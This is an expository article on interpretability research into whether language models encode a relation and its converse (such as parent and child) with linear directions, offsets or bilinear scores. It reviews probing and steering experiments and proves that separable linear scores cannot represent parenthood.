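# Can language models represent a relation and its converse with linear feature directions?

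## Relations, converses and linear features

A linear feature is a direction in a neural network's internal vector space that represents a concept, such as "this text is in French". Interpretability researchers look for these directions in language models, use them to detect concepts, and shift the model's internal state along them to change what it writes. Many of the concepts they have found are attributes of a single thing or a single text. A relation such as parenthood instead holds between two things in a certain order, and the same fact can be described from either end. If one person is the parent of another, the second is the child of the first. It is an open question whether a direction, or some other simple linear device, can represent both descriptions at once.

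### Relations and their converses

A relation r is a set of ordered pairs (s, o), where s is the subject and o is the object. For example, if Alice is the parent of Beth and Carol is the parent of Dan, then "is the parent of" for these four people is the set {(Alice, Beth), (Carol, Dan)}. The converse of r holds of (o, s) exactly when r holds of (s, o). In this example, the converse is "is the child of", or {(Beth, Alice), (Dan, Carol)}. A relation can also be written as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Transposing the table, or swapping its rows and columns, gives the table of the converse. Many machine learning papers call the converse the "inverse relation", but the inverse of a matrix is generally not its transpose, so "converse" is safer.

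The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016) classifies two-place relations by whether they still hold when the order of the pair is reversed. A symmetric relation, such as "is married to", holds of (o, s) whenever it holds of (s, o). An asymmetric relation, such as "is the parent of", never holds in both orders. "Loves" is neither, since love is sometimes returned and sometimes not. Symmetry is a property that only some relations have, whereas taking the converse is an operation that applies to any relation. The converse is the same as the original relation only if that relation is symmetric.

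The converse is also easy to confuse with the negation. Four people make sixteen ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves. "Is the parent of" holds of two pairs, "is the child of" holds of two others, and "is not the parent of" holds of fourteen. The fourteen include both child pairs, because parenthood is asymmetric, but they also include (Alice, Dan), and Alice is not Dan's child. The difference matters when someone measures parenthood with a number that can be negative, because a negative value might mean "child of" or only "not parent of".

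Philosophers disagree about whether a relation and its converse are distinct. The encyclopedia sets out three principles that each seem right but cannot all be true. The first is that every non-symmetric relation has a converse distinct from it. The second is that Alice's being the parent of Beth is the same state of affairs as Beth's being the child of Alice. The third is that no single state arises from the holding of two different relations. Directionalists, who think that a relation runs from one thing to another, must reject one of the three or explain why their view does not commit them to distinct converses. Positionalists instead think that parenthood has two unordered positions and that the fact consists in Alice's occupying one and Beth's occupying the other, so there is no separate converse. These views do not settle how a network stores relations, but both have counterparts among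 proposed vector encodings, some of which use a vector from subject to object while others use labelled slots.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. An activation is the vector it computes at one token position and one layer. Today's language models are built on a design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a stack of layers that share one running vector per position, the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back through another linear projection. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds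 of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention heads in these layers read information at one position and write it at another, so after a few layers the vector at "Beth" can carry information about Alice, and information about a relation between the two can appear at either name. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change what the model does. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect a concept to correspond to a single coordinate of the residual stream, so researchers look for directions.

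### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a model encodes concepts as directions whose weighted sum makes up the activation. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where x is the activation, each vᵢ is a vector of length one that stands for a feature, and aᵢ is the strength of that feature. To recover the strength of feature j, take the inner product of x with vⱼ. The result is aⱼ plus a term aᵢ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ for every other feature i. These extra terms are small if the directions are nearly at right angles and most features are absent at any one time, and then the inner product gives roughly aⱼ. The directions can only be *nearly* at right angles when the model has more features than dimensions, a condition called superposition. The formula describes an unordered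 set of features, and a plain sum of entity vectors loses the order on which a relation depends.

Researchers differ on how much of a model the formula is supposed to cover. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as transformers that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't claim every feature is linear. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs at a time.

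Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on which feature it is trained to detect. In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent. A search for "parent of" could fail in the same way if the model uses a related distinction that nobody has thought to look for.

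Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) give the most exact version of the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the last step of a language model, a vector λ(x) represents the context x, a vector γ(y) represents each word y, and the probability of y as the next word is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). They define a concept as something one can vary while holding everything else fixed, and specify it through counterfactual pairs of words, such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen") for male⇒female. The concept has a linear representation among the word vectors if the differences γ("woman") − γ("man"), γ("queen") − γ("king") and so on all point in the direction of a single vector u.

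The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are λ(x)ᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")), because the normalising constant cancels. By assumption, this equals αλ(x)ᵀu for some positive number α. So the same u works as a linear probe on the context vector for every pair that shows the concept.

For steering, Park and colleagues define a second vector, w, in the space of context vectors. It has a positive inner product with u and zero inner product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of this one, such as English⇒French. Adding c times w to λ(x) then raises the odds of "queen" over "king" as c grows, without changing the odds of French over English. The vectors u and w need not coincide under the ordinary inner product, but they do under a suitably chosen one, which they estimate from the covariance of the word vectors.

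This was tested on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was thing⇒part, which pairs an entity with something related to it, but country⇒capital does too, and it did have a direction. Adding the male⇒female vector to the context "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five.

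Each concept in this scheme has an order, and reversing the order reverses the sign of its vector, so the vector for female⇒male is minus the vector for male⇒female. This swaps two values of one attribute. Swapping the roles of two people in a relation seems to be a different operation, and the theorems do not establish that a sign change performs it. The theorems also apply only to the last layer, whereas most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

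### What probes and steering show

A probe is a simple function that a researcher fits to activations to predict some property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the prediction of a linear probe as g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are the fitted parameters, and g turns the result into a label. For example, a researcher could collect activations at the names of many children and fit W and b to output the name of each child's parent. If the probe then correctly outputs "Alice" for Beth, whose activation was not used in the fitting, Beth's activation contains her parent's name in a form that a linear function can extract.

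A probe's success in recovering a property does not show that the model uses that property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an experiment with synthetic data in which probes recovered a property well above chance even though it was pure noise for the model's task. A probe can also rely on correlations. Park and colleagues give the example that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness.

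Steering directly tests whether a model uses a direction. The researcher adds a vector to an activation while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as expected. This gives much better evidence than probing about what later layers do with the direction, but it also has problems. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can change from layer to layer and are rarely exactly orthogonal, so steering along one may also change the activation along others. The best vector for reading a concept may also be a poor one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas show how this could happen with a hypothetical layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector t′ to each token's vector t, giving t + At′. A feature v then appears as v on its own token and as Av on the next. A probe fitted at the end of a prompt, on a neutral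 word that follows the one carrying the feature, would find only Av, while later layers might respond mostly to v.

### Three meanings of "relation feature"

Lee and colleagues, like much of the literature, use "feature" for relations as well as concepts. Applied to relations, the word has at least three meanings. One is knowledge about particular entities that the model learned in training and stores in its weights. A model with such knowledge answers "Who is Beth's parent?" with "Alice" even when the prompt contains only the question. The reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A", concerns this kind of knowledge.

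It can also refer to a relation that the prompt states. If a model is given the two sentences about Alice, Beth, Carol and Dan and asked who Dan's parent is, it has to keep track of each person's role in the relation throughout the text, but it needs no prior knowledge of them. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, study this case with sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", where the two nouns could equally well be swapped.

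Finally, a direction could represent the type of relation, for example that the topic is parenthood, regardless of who the parent and child are. Such a direction could exist without encoding whether Alice is Beth's parent or Beth is Alice's. A result about one of the three therefore does not carry over to the others without further evidence.

### Two tests

A model represents a relation and its converse "symmetrically" if the two directions of the fact share one representation. The relation itself need not be symmetric, and parenthood is not. Sharing one representation can have a weaker or a stronger sense, which the two tests below distinguish. The names of the tests do not come from the literature.

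An encoding passes the *read-out test* if one set of parameters reads both directions, up to a fixed operation such as a sign change or a transpose. Suppose a researcher fits a probe only on questions about parents. The fixed operation must turn those parameters into a probe that answers questions about children, with no further fitting. The researcher has to choose the operation beforehand, without tuning it to the data. Tuning it could amount to training a second probe for the child, and that probe's success would show only that the activation contains both answers somewhere.

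The *edit test* checks whether an edit that changes the answer in one direction also changes the converse answer to match. For example, an edit to the weights or to an activation might make Carol the parent of Beth instead of Alice. The model should then name Carol when asked for Beth's parent. To pass, it should also count Beth, along with Dan, among Carol's children, and stop naming Beth as Alice's child. When the edit changes the relation type instead, a vector that turns a question about someone's parent into one about their employer should also turn a question about someone's child into one about their employee.

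A model could pass either test and fail the other. It might store two separate copies of the fact, one for the relation and one for its converse, whose parameters happen to be related by a sign change. It would then pass the read-out test, but editing the first copy would not change the second. Or it might store the fact once and compute the converse answer through several nonlinear steps. The edit would then carry over, even though no fixed linear operation reads out both the relation and its converse.

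The encodings to test in these ways are a single direction, a fixed offset between two entities, a linear map from one entity to the other, a bilinear form or tensor that scores pairs of entities, and the binding of fillers to roles.

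## One direction for a whole relation

The simplest linear encoding of a relation adds inner products with fixed directions and compares the total with a threshold. This can work for "is older than" but not for "is the parent of".

### Adding two entities loses their order

Suppose an activation is just the sum of two entity vectors, x + y. Since x + y = y + x, the pairs (x, y) and (y, x) have the same activation. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. The sum of the duck and capybara vectors is the same when the capybara is perched on the duck, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish the two scenes. Adding a third vector r for "parent of" does not help, because Alice + Beth + r is the same whichever of the two is the parent. With two facts in the sum, we also can't recover who is related to whom, because Alice + Beth + Carol + Dan + 2r is the same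 whether Alice is paired with Beth or with Dan.

A transformer can preserve the order of the names because it keeps a separate activation at each token and can transform one entity's vector before adding it to another, which is how binding by matrices or tensors preserves order. But when a researcher averages activations over a whole sentence, the order of the activations is lost, since an average is a sum divided by a constant. The average then contains information about order only if the model has already encoded it in the individual activations.

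### Scoring each entity separately

Now suppose that a researcher has a separate activation for each person and knows which one is the proposed parent. A linear probe on the two activations computes

f(s, o) = u·s + v·o + b

and answers "yes" if the result is positive. The vectors u and v can differ, so the probe can give (Alice, Beth) and (Beth, Alice) different scores. It should accept (Alice, Beth) and (Carol, Dan) and reject (Alice, Dan) and (Carol, Beth). But consider the sums of the scores:

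f(Alice, Beth) + f(Carol, Dan) = u·Alice + v·Beth + u·Carol + v·Dan + 2b

f(Alice, Dan) + f(Carol, Beth) = u·Alice + v·Dan + u·Carol + v·Beth + 2b

The right-hand sides contain the same terms, so the two sums are equal. The first sum is positive if the probe accepts both true pairs, and the second is zero or negative if it rejects both false pairs. Since the sums are equal, no choice of u, v and b can do both.

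The proof holds for any number of dimensions, so it also applies to larger models. It still holds if nonlinear functions replace u·s and v·o, as long as each function depends on only one of the two people. The score needs a term that depends on both people together, such as the product in a bilinear score. Without one, the probe can learn that Alice looks like a parent and that Dan looks like a child, but not that they belong to different families.

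Researchers who trained classifiers on pairs of word vectors ran into this problem with hypernyms. A hypernym is a word for a more general category, so "animal" is a hypernym of "dog", and "dog" is a hyponym of "animal". The researchers usually gave the classifier the two word vectors side by side or their difference, and a linear classifier on either input gives a score of the form above. *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* (2018) reviews evidence that such methods learn only whether each word fits its own slot. For example, they learn that "animal" is often a hypernym, regardless of the other word. In *HyperLex* (2016), people rated how far one thing is a type of another on a scale up to 10, and gave (plant, animal) 0.13 and (mammal, animal) 10.0. A linear regression on word vectors predicted 6.95 and 7.14 for the same pairs.

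Order theory describes exactly which relations a separable score can express. Bouyssou and Marchant define a biorder as a relation that holds of (s, o) exactly when f(s) > g(o), for some function f of the first item and some function g of the second. *On realizable biorders and the biorder dimension of a relation* (1984) gives an equivalent condition. If the relation holds of (a, d) and of (b, e), it must also hold of (a, e) or of (b, d). Parenthood breaks this condition if there are two separate families. A test of a single ability satisfies it, because if one student solves one problem and another student solves a second, the better student should be able to solve both. Bouyssou and Doignon trace the idea to such scales in psychology, which Louis Guttman introduced in the 1940s.

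The 1984 paper also discusses how to build an arbitrary relation out of several biorders. For parenthood, two are enough if each child has only one listed parent. For example, Alice and Beth could share the family number 1, and Carol and Dan the number 2. A parent and child pass on one score if the parent's number is no larger than the child's, and on the other if it is no smaller, so only the true pairs pass on both. A neural network could combine two scores in this way with a nonlinear step, but it would first need to write matching family numbers into the activations of parents and children. Those numbers already contain most of the information needed to represent the relation.

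### Orderings fit on one axis

"Is older than" meets the biorder condition. Suppose that w·x gives the age of person x, and define

f(s, o) = w·s − w·o

The score f(s, o) is positive if s is older than o, negative if s is younger, and zero if they are the same age. The score for the converse, "is younger than", is −f(s, o). One vector can therefore represent both relations, and the fixed operation that the read-out test requires is a change of sign. If the model computes both answers from positions on this axis, the encoding also passes the edit test, because moving Alice past Beth changes the answers to both "Is Alice older than Beth?" and "Is Beth younger than Alice?"

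For some biorders, getting the converse requires exchanging u and v rather than changing the sign of the score. Christophe, Doignon and Fiorini (2004) note that the biorders in which nothing is related to itself are exactly the interval orders, in which one interval lies wholly before another. For example, "died before the birth of" is scored by the birth year of the object o minus the death year of the subject s, so it needs one direction for births and another for deaths. Changing the sign gives a positive score if s was still alive when o was born, which is not the converse. The converse is scored by the birth year of s minus the death year of o, which exchanging u and v gives.

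Some small transformers trained from scratch learn to represent an ordering along a single axis. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer models on a hidden ordering of 10, 15 or 20 items. The models saw only comparisons between neighbouring items and were tested on pairs further apart. When they generalised well to those pairs, the items' embeddings lay close to a line, arranged in the hidden order. With 15 items, the correlation between position on the line and true rank was 0.96.

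Singh also proves that, in a simplified version of the problem, the shortest embeddings that solve it lie on a line. Suppose the model measures each item's rank along a fixed direction w, and neighbouring items must differ by at least some margin in that direction. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters during training, favours the shortest embeddings that meet this requirement. Any part of an embedding at right angles to w adds length without affecting a comparison, so the shortest embeddings have no such part. They all lie along w, in order and evenly spaced. But the training data contained every neighbouring pair in both orders, so the experiment doesn't show that a model taught only "less than" could also answer "greater than".

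Singh looked for similar lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model. Size adjectives and digits had fairly clear ones. Months fit a line less well, as one would expect of a cycle in which December comes just before January. The three directions were nearly at right angles, with cosines below 0.2 in absolute value, so this model seems to use a separate axis for each ordering rather than one direction for "more than". Singh did not edit the axes, so these results are correlational.

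El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, intervened on a comparison. They asked Llama 3 8B questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" A five-component linear model could predict birth years from the activations at the names, with an R² above 0.8. They then shifted the activation at the second name along the first of the five components. This flipped Llama 3's yes-or-no answer much more often than a shift in a random direction did, but only in about the first half of the layers. The results for birth years were similar in two other models. For latitudes, the advantage over a random direction was smaller, and Llama 3's answers were close to chance even before the intervention.

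This is good evidence that a model can use an ordered axis to answer a question about two entities, but it does not meet the edit test. The measure counts every changed answer, including changes in the wrong direction, and the comparison does not check whether the answer to the converse question changed to match. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) proposes a stricter standard, under which larger shifts should have larger effects and the sign of the shift should match the sign of the change. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that a push along a number direction made the model output a larger number in up to 73 per cent of cases. The experiment pushed only upwards, so it does not test whether a push in the opposite direction would make the number smaller.

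Linear directions can also encode order in time. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages and found that its activations linearly encode how recently it was trained on an entity. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) studied two models and found in each a direction, within a single attention head, that tracks when a passage appeared in the prompt. Removing this direction lowered performance on questions about order by 10 to 15 per cent, to near chance.

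The most direct test of whether converse relations have opposite directions uses spatial relations. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) ran sentences such as "The cup is above the table" through the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and fitted a direction vector for each of six relations. If the model places objects on three axes, the vector for "below" should be minus the vector for "above", and the same should hold for left and right and for front and behind. At layer 24, left and right scored 0.96 on a measure where 1 appears to mean exactly opposite, but above and below scored only 0.45, and front and behind 0.11. After projection into the three dimensions in which the vectors vary most, all three pairs scored above 0.97.

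The projection may have produced some of this agreement. The standard method first subtracts the mean of the vectors, which makes any two vectors exact opposites, though the effect is weaker with six. The vectors could also share an axis and still score low in the full space if each contains other information, such as which preposition the sentence used.

Tehenan and colleagues also steered the model along these axes, changing the sign to switch between converses, and asked it where the object was. Out of 100 trials for each relation, steering succeeded in all 100 for both "above" and "below", 100 for "left" and 79 for "right", and 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but "behind" is a single word and did far worse. They found that the activations of the second object roughly mirrored those of the first,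 as one would expect if the model placed both objects on the same axes. The edit test requires asking where the second object is after moving the first, which they did not do.

### One feature for each fact

A model can still represent parenthood with directions if it uses many of them. It could add an atomic feature for "has parent Alice" to Beth's activation and another for "has parent Carol" to Dan's. A linear probe for the first feature would classify Beth as positive and Dan as negative. This does not contradict the proof above, because the probe's direction now depends on the proposed parent, whereas u and v had to be the same for every pair.

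Representing relations this way requires many features. With 10,000 people, "has parent X" takes 10,000 directions, and each further relation takes 10,000 more. If each feature instead stands for a complete fact, such as "Alice is the parent of Beth", one relation could need up to 100 million features, one for each ordered pair of people. A model that has memorised a fixed set of families needs features only for the true pairs, but any pair could be true in a prompt. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the same growth, from m features to m², for a scheme that combines every feature of one vector with every feature of another. Superposition may make room for many of these features, but some combinations will be too rare in the data for a feature-finding algorithm to discover.

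Atomic features do not automatically provide the converse either. A researcher with everyone's activations can use the "has parent Alice" direction both ways, by checking which parent feature Beth has or by searching for everyone who has the "has parent Alice" feature. This passes the read-out test. But a model given only the question "Who is Alice's child?" has no activation for Beth to search. It could store "has child Beth" in Alice's activation, but that is a separate feature. No fixed operation turns one into the other, and editing one does not change the other. If the "has parent X" directions all came from applying the same matrix to X's vector, that matrix would replace the list of directions, and the encoding would be a linear map or a bilinear score rather than a collection of atomic features.

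### Hypernyms and hyponyms in three models

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) studied a relation and its converse together. They took 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", and ran them through Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a linear probe to choose among the five classes. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs, so the probe could not succeed by memorising particular words.

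They also reversed the order of the words in each test pair and swapped the labels "hypernym" and "hyponym". Finally, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features from a large dictionary, to look for the features behind the probe's decisions. For each relation, they selected the features with the largest probe weights, 256 in Llama and 296 in the smaller models. They then ablated these features by setting them to zero and measured the drop rate, which is the share of test items that the probe labelled correctly before the ablation and incorrectly afterwards.

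| Measurement | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms: accuracy at best layer | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Hyponyms: accuracy at best layer | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernyms: original order, then reversed | 0.69, 0.60 | 0.71, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |
| Hyponyms: original order, then reversed | 0.67, 0.43 | 0.74, 0.45 | 0.89, 0.65 |
| Hypernyms: drop rate after ablation | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
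| Hyponyms: drop rate after ablation | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

The reversal results show that averaging did not remove all the information about order. A probe that ignored order would give a pair the same label after the swap, so in Llama it would get at most about 12 per cent of the reversed pairs right. The actual probe got 65 to 81 per cent. The activations must therefore have contained some information about each word's position or role before they were averaged.

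The probe may still have learned to order words by generality rather than to recognize a relation between particular words. "Animal" is more general than "dog", so a direction for generality, together with information about which word came first, would be enough to tell hypernyms from hyponyms, but not to tell that "plant" is unrelated to "animal". Testing the probe on unrelated pairs that differ in generality as much as the hypernym pairs do would be a good way to check whether it had learned more than the ordering.

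Diera and Scherp found that removing the selected features from Llama reduced the probe's margin by only 0.18 standardised units for hypernyms, compared with 0.94 for hyponyms. The margin is the probe's score for the correct relation minus its highest score among the other three. Adding the features to unrelated pairs raised the margin much more, by 3.07 units for hypernyms and 2.97 for hyponyms. They conclude that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly across many features, which makes it easy to strengthen and hard to suppress, while hyponymy relies on a small set that is easy to disrupt. Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect. In the two smaller models, the effects were weak or unstable.

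The drop rates are much closer together than the margins, at 0.35 for hypernyms and 0.41 for hyponyms. Only items that the probe labelled correctly before the ablation can count as drops, and the probe was less accurate on hypernyms. Dividing each drop rate by the accuracy at the best layer gives about 0.47 for hypernyms and 0.49 for hyponyms. This correction is rough, because the accuracies come from a probe on the full activations rather than on the sparse features. Still, it suggests that the contrast is mostly in the probe's confidence and much less in how often it changed its answer.

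This contrast is weak evidence about converses because the hypernym and hyponym sets share no word pairs, even in reverse order. The difference between −0.18 and −0.94 could therefore come from the words as well as the direction of the relation. The result still counts somewhat against a single axis, because if the two relations were opposite ends of one axis, ablating it should affect both about equally. A better experiment would choose features using "dog relates to animal", ablate them, and then test the probe on "animal relates to dog".

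The reversal test uses the same pairs in both orders, but it is not quite the read-out test because the probe learned "hypernym" and "hyponym" as separate classes with separate weights. The researchers did not derive one from the other by a fixed operation. The best layer also often differed between the original and reversed orders.

All of the ablation effects are changes in the probe's labels. Diera and Scherp do not claim that the same features affect the words the model produces, and for directed relations a probe's labels can differ from the model's answers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a linear probe with the model's yes-or-no answers to matched questions about whether c causes e and whether e causes c. It reports that models can encode the direction of causation internally and still fail to express it in their answers.

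## A relation as a fixed offset between two entities

A relation could also be a fixed step from one entity's vector to another's. If s is the vector of the subject and o the vector of the object, the model is

o ≈ s + v

where v is the same for every pair in the relation. The idea became popular with word2vec, a method that Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013 for learning a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the best-known example: subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector closest to "queen". Nobody trained these vectors to have fixed offsets.

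TransE, which Bordes and colleagues introduced in the same year, does train for them. It learns vectors for the entities and relations in a knowledge graph, a database of (subject, relation, object) facts. Training makes the distance ‖s + v − o‖ small for true facts (*Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing*, 2021).

### The converse is a change of sign

If o ≈ s + v, then s ≈ o − v, so the vector for the converse is −v. The distance ‖o − v − s‖ equals ‖s + v − o‖. The offset model therefore passes the read-out test with a change of sign and no further fitting, which makes it the neatest linear account of a relation and its converse.

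For example, let v = (0, 2) and give the two families these positions:

- Alice (1, 0) and Beth (1, 2)
- Carol (4, 0) and Dan (4, 2)

Alice + v is Beth, Carol + v is Dan, and Beth − v is Alice. In this model, Dan is not Alice's child because Alice + v is 3 units from Dan, and Beth is not Alice's parent because Beth + v is (1, 4), which is 4 units from Alice.

A score that treats each person separately cannot do this. The offset model can, because its squared distance contains a term that depends on both people together:

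‖s + v − o‖² = ‖s − o‖² + 2v·(s − o) + ‖v‖²

The first term measures how close the two people are. Swapping them changes only the middle term, which depends on their positions along v. So the offset model combines closeness with an ordering on one axis, like the one for "is older than". In the example, the first coordinate works like a family number and the second like a generation number.

The model can also pass the edit test. Moving Beth to (4, 2) makes Carol her parent, puts Beth at the same point as Dan, Carol + v, and leaves nobody at Alice + v. If the model computes both answers from these positions, they both change. But if Beth's employer is also at a fixed offset from her, the move changes her employer too.

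### Siblings and spouses

Now suppose Alice has a second child, Ben. He must also be at Alice + v, which is (1, 2), the same point as Beth. *Runtime Performances Benchmark for Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* (2020) notes that TransE gives all the objects of one subject very similar vectors, even if those objects are completely different entities.

Allowing some error lets siblings have different positions. If Beth is at (0.5, 2) and Ben is at (1.5, 2), each is 0.5 units from Alice + v. Subtracting v from either gives a point 0.5 units from Alice, so changing the sign of v still approximately represents the converse. But if the error is at most ε, two siblings can be at most 2ε apart, and everything else that distinguishes them has to fit within that distance.

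Half-siblings cause a worse problem. Beth's other parent, Eve, must be at Beth − v, where Alice is. The exact model therefore represents Eve as Ben's parent too, even if she isn't. *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function* (2019) lists the general limitation that if one entity has a relation to everything in a set, any other entity that has the relation to one member must have it to all of them.

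The same paper argues that if a symmetric relation is a fixed offset v, the two related entities must have the same vector. If Alice is married to Eve, then Alice + v = Eve and Eve + v = Alice. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Alice + 2v = Alice, so v = 0.

A weaker version of the model requires a fixed offset in only part of the activation. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) proposes that word2vec-style arithmetic works in language models only within a subspace for meaning, because activations also contain unrelated information, such as the first letter of a word. Beth and Ben could then share a position in a subspace for parenthood and differ everywhere else. This doesn't help with half-siblings, because the same contradiction arises inside the subspace.

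Another way is to replace addition with rotation, as *RotatE* (2019) does. The converse is then the opposite rotation. A half turn is its own converse, so it can represent marriage without requiring spouses to have the same vector. But a rotation still takes Alice to only one point, so Beth and Ben still have the same vector. A third option is to multiply s by a matrix before adding the offset, as *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) does with o = βWs + b, which reduces to a fixed offset when βW is the identity.

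### Reversed analogies in word vectors

Testing the sign change requires subtracting v from a new object and checking whether the result is close to the right subject. Comparing the average of o − s with the average of s − o over the same pairs can't test it, because one average is always minus the other, for any vectors.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested the offset method on word2vec vectors with 14 categories of analogy. For a problem such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what?", the method adds the offset Greece − Athens to Paris and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, excluding the three words in the question. For the reversed problem, "Greece is to Athens as France is to what?", it subtracts the same offset from France.

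Reversing the problems lowered accuracy by 0.11 on average. For well-known capitals, accuracy was 0.90 from capital to country and 0.53 from country to capital. For American cities, it was 0.69 from city to state and 0.17 from state to city. Linzen attributes the drop for cities to many of them sharing a state, which makes their offsets to it unlikely to be the same. A state also has many cities, and only one of them counts as the correct answer. Neither explanation accounts for the drop for capitals.

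The drop does not show that −v is the wrong vector for the converse. If s + v misses o by some error, o − v misses s by the same error with the opposite sign, so the two misses are equally long. But the number of other words near each target can differ. Linzen found evidence for this with a baseline that ignores the offset and returns the nearest neighbour of the last word in the question. Across categories, the change in the baseline's accuracy when the relation was reversed correlated at 0.72 with the change in the offset method's accuracy.

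Even a high score in both directions would be weak evidence for a fixed offset. When Linzen allowed the words in the question as answers, the nearest word was the starting word in 93 per cent of cases. For plurals, a step in the wrong direction still gave the right answer 45 per cent of the time, because the vectors for a noun's singular and plural are so close together.

*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) points out that the offsets from countries to capitals may be nearly parallel just because countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another. To represent "capital of", the offset should take France closer to Paris than to Beijing. Otherwise, it captures only what kind of thing each word is, a weakness it shares with separable probes. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) found that vector differences capture many grammatical relations well but relations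 of meaning less well.

### Offsets inside a transformer

The best evidence that language models use fixed offsets comes from *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023). They mainly studied the tasks of naming a country's capital, capitalising a word, and putting a verb in the past tense. At each layer, they applied the model's final decoding step to the residual stream to see which word ranked highest. When they gave GPT-2 Medium one worked example and asked for the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The feed-forward network in layer 19, which processes each position separately, caused the change by adding a vector to the residual stream.

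They then tested whether this vector worked for other countries. They gave the model a repeating string of words, such as "table mug free China", which led it to predict "China" and had no hint about capitals. They replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Poland prompt. On average, the correct capital rose from about the tenth most likely word to about the third, and it became the most likely word in 21.3 per cent of cases. The corresponding vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5 per cent of cases, and the one for the past tense in 7.8 per cent. The intervention had no real effect on about 37 per cent of the countries, perhaps because GPT-2 Medium had not learned their capitals well. In the larger GPT-J, the capitalising vector worked well but the other two were weaker.

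Geometrically, a fixed offset should fail when many subjects share an object, and the results are consistent with this. Merullo and colleagues tested six more tasks and did not see the intermediate stage, in which the subject is the top word, for nationalities, official languages or categories of animal. GPT-2 Medium still got 73 per cent of the nationalities and 71 per cent of the languages right, so it must have used another method. But noun plurals also mostly lacked the intermediate stage, even though each noun has one plural, so a one-to-one relation is not enough to produce that stage.

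The model seems to use these offsets to recall what it learned in training. When the prompt already contained the answer, "Warsaw" became the top prediction without "Poland" coming first. Similarly, in the capitalising task, removing 24 feed-forward networks from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, cut accuracy by 73 per cent when the model had to capitalise the answer itself but by only 17 per cent when it could copy the answer from the prompt. So there is no reason to expect the same mechanism for a family described in the prompt.

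### Vectors that trigger a task

A vector can make a model name capitals without being the offset from countries to capitals. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with ten examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals, and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. They then inserted each average into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector for the task is the sum of the averages for the heads that raised this probability most, ten of them in GPT-J.

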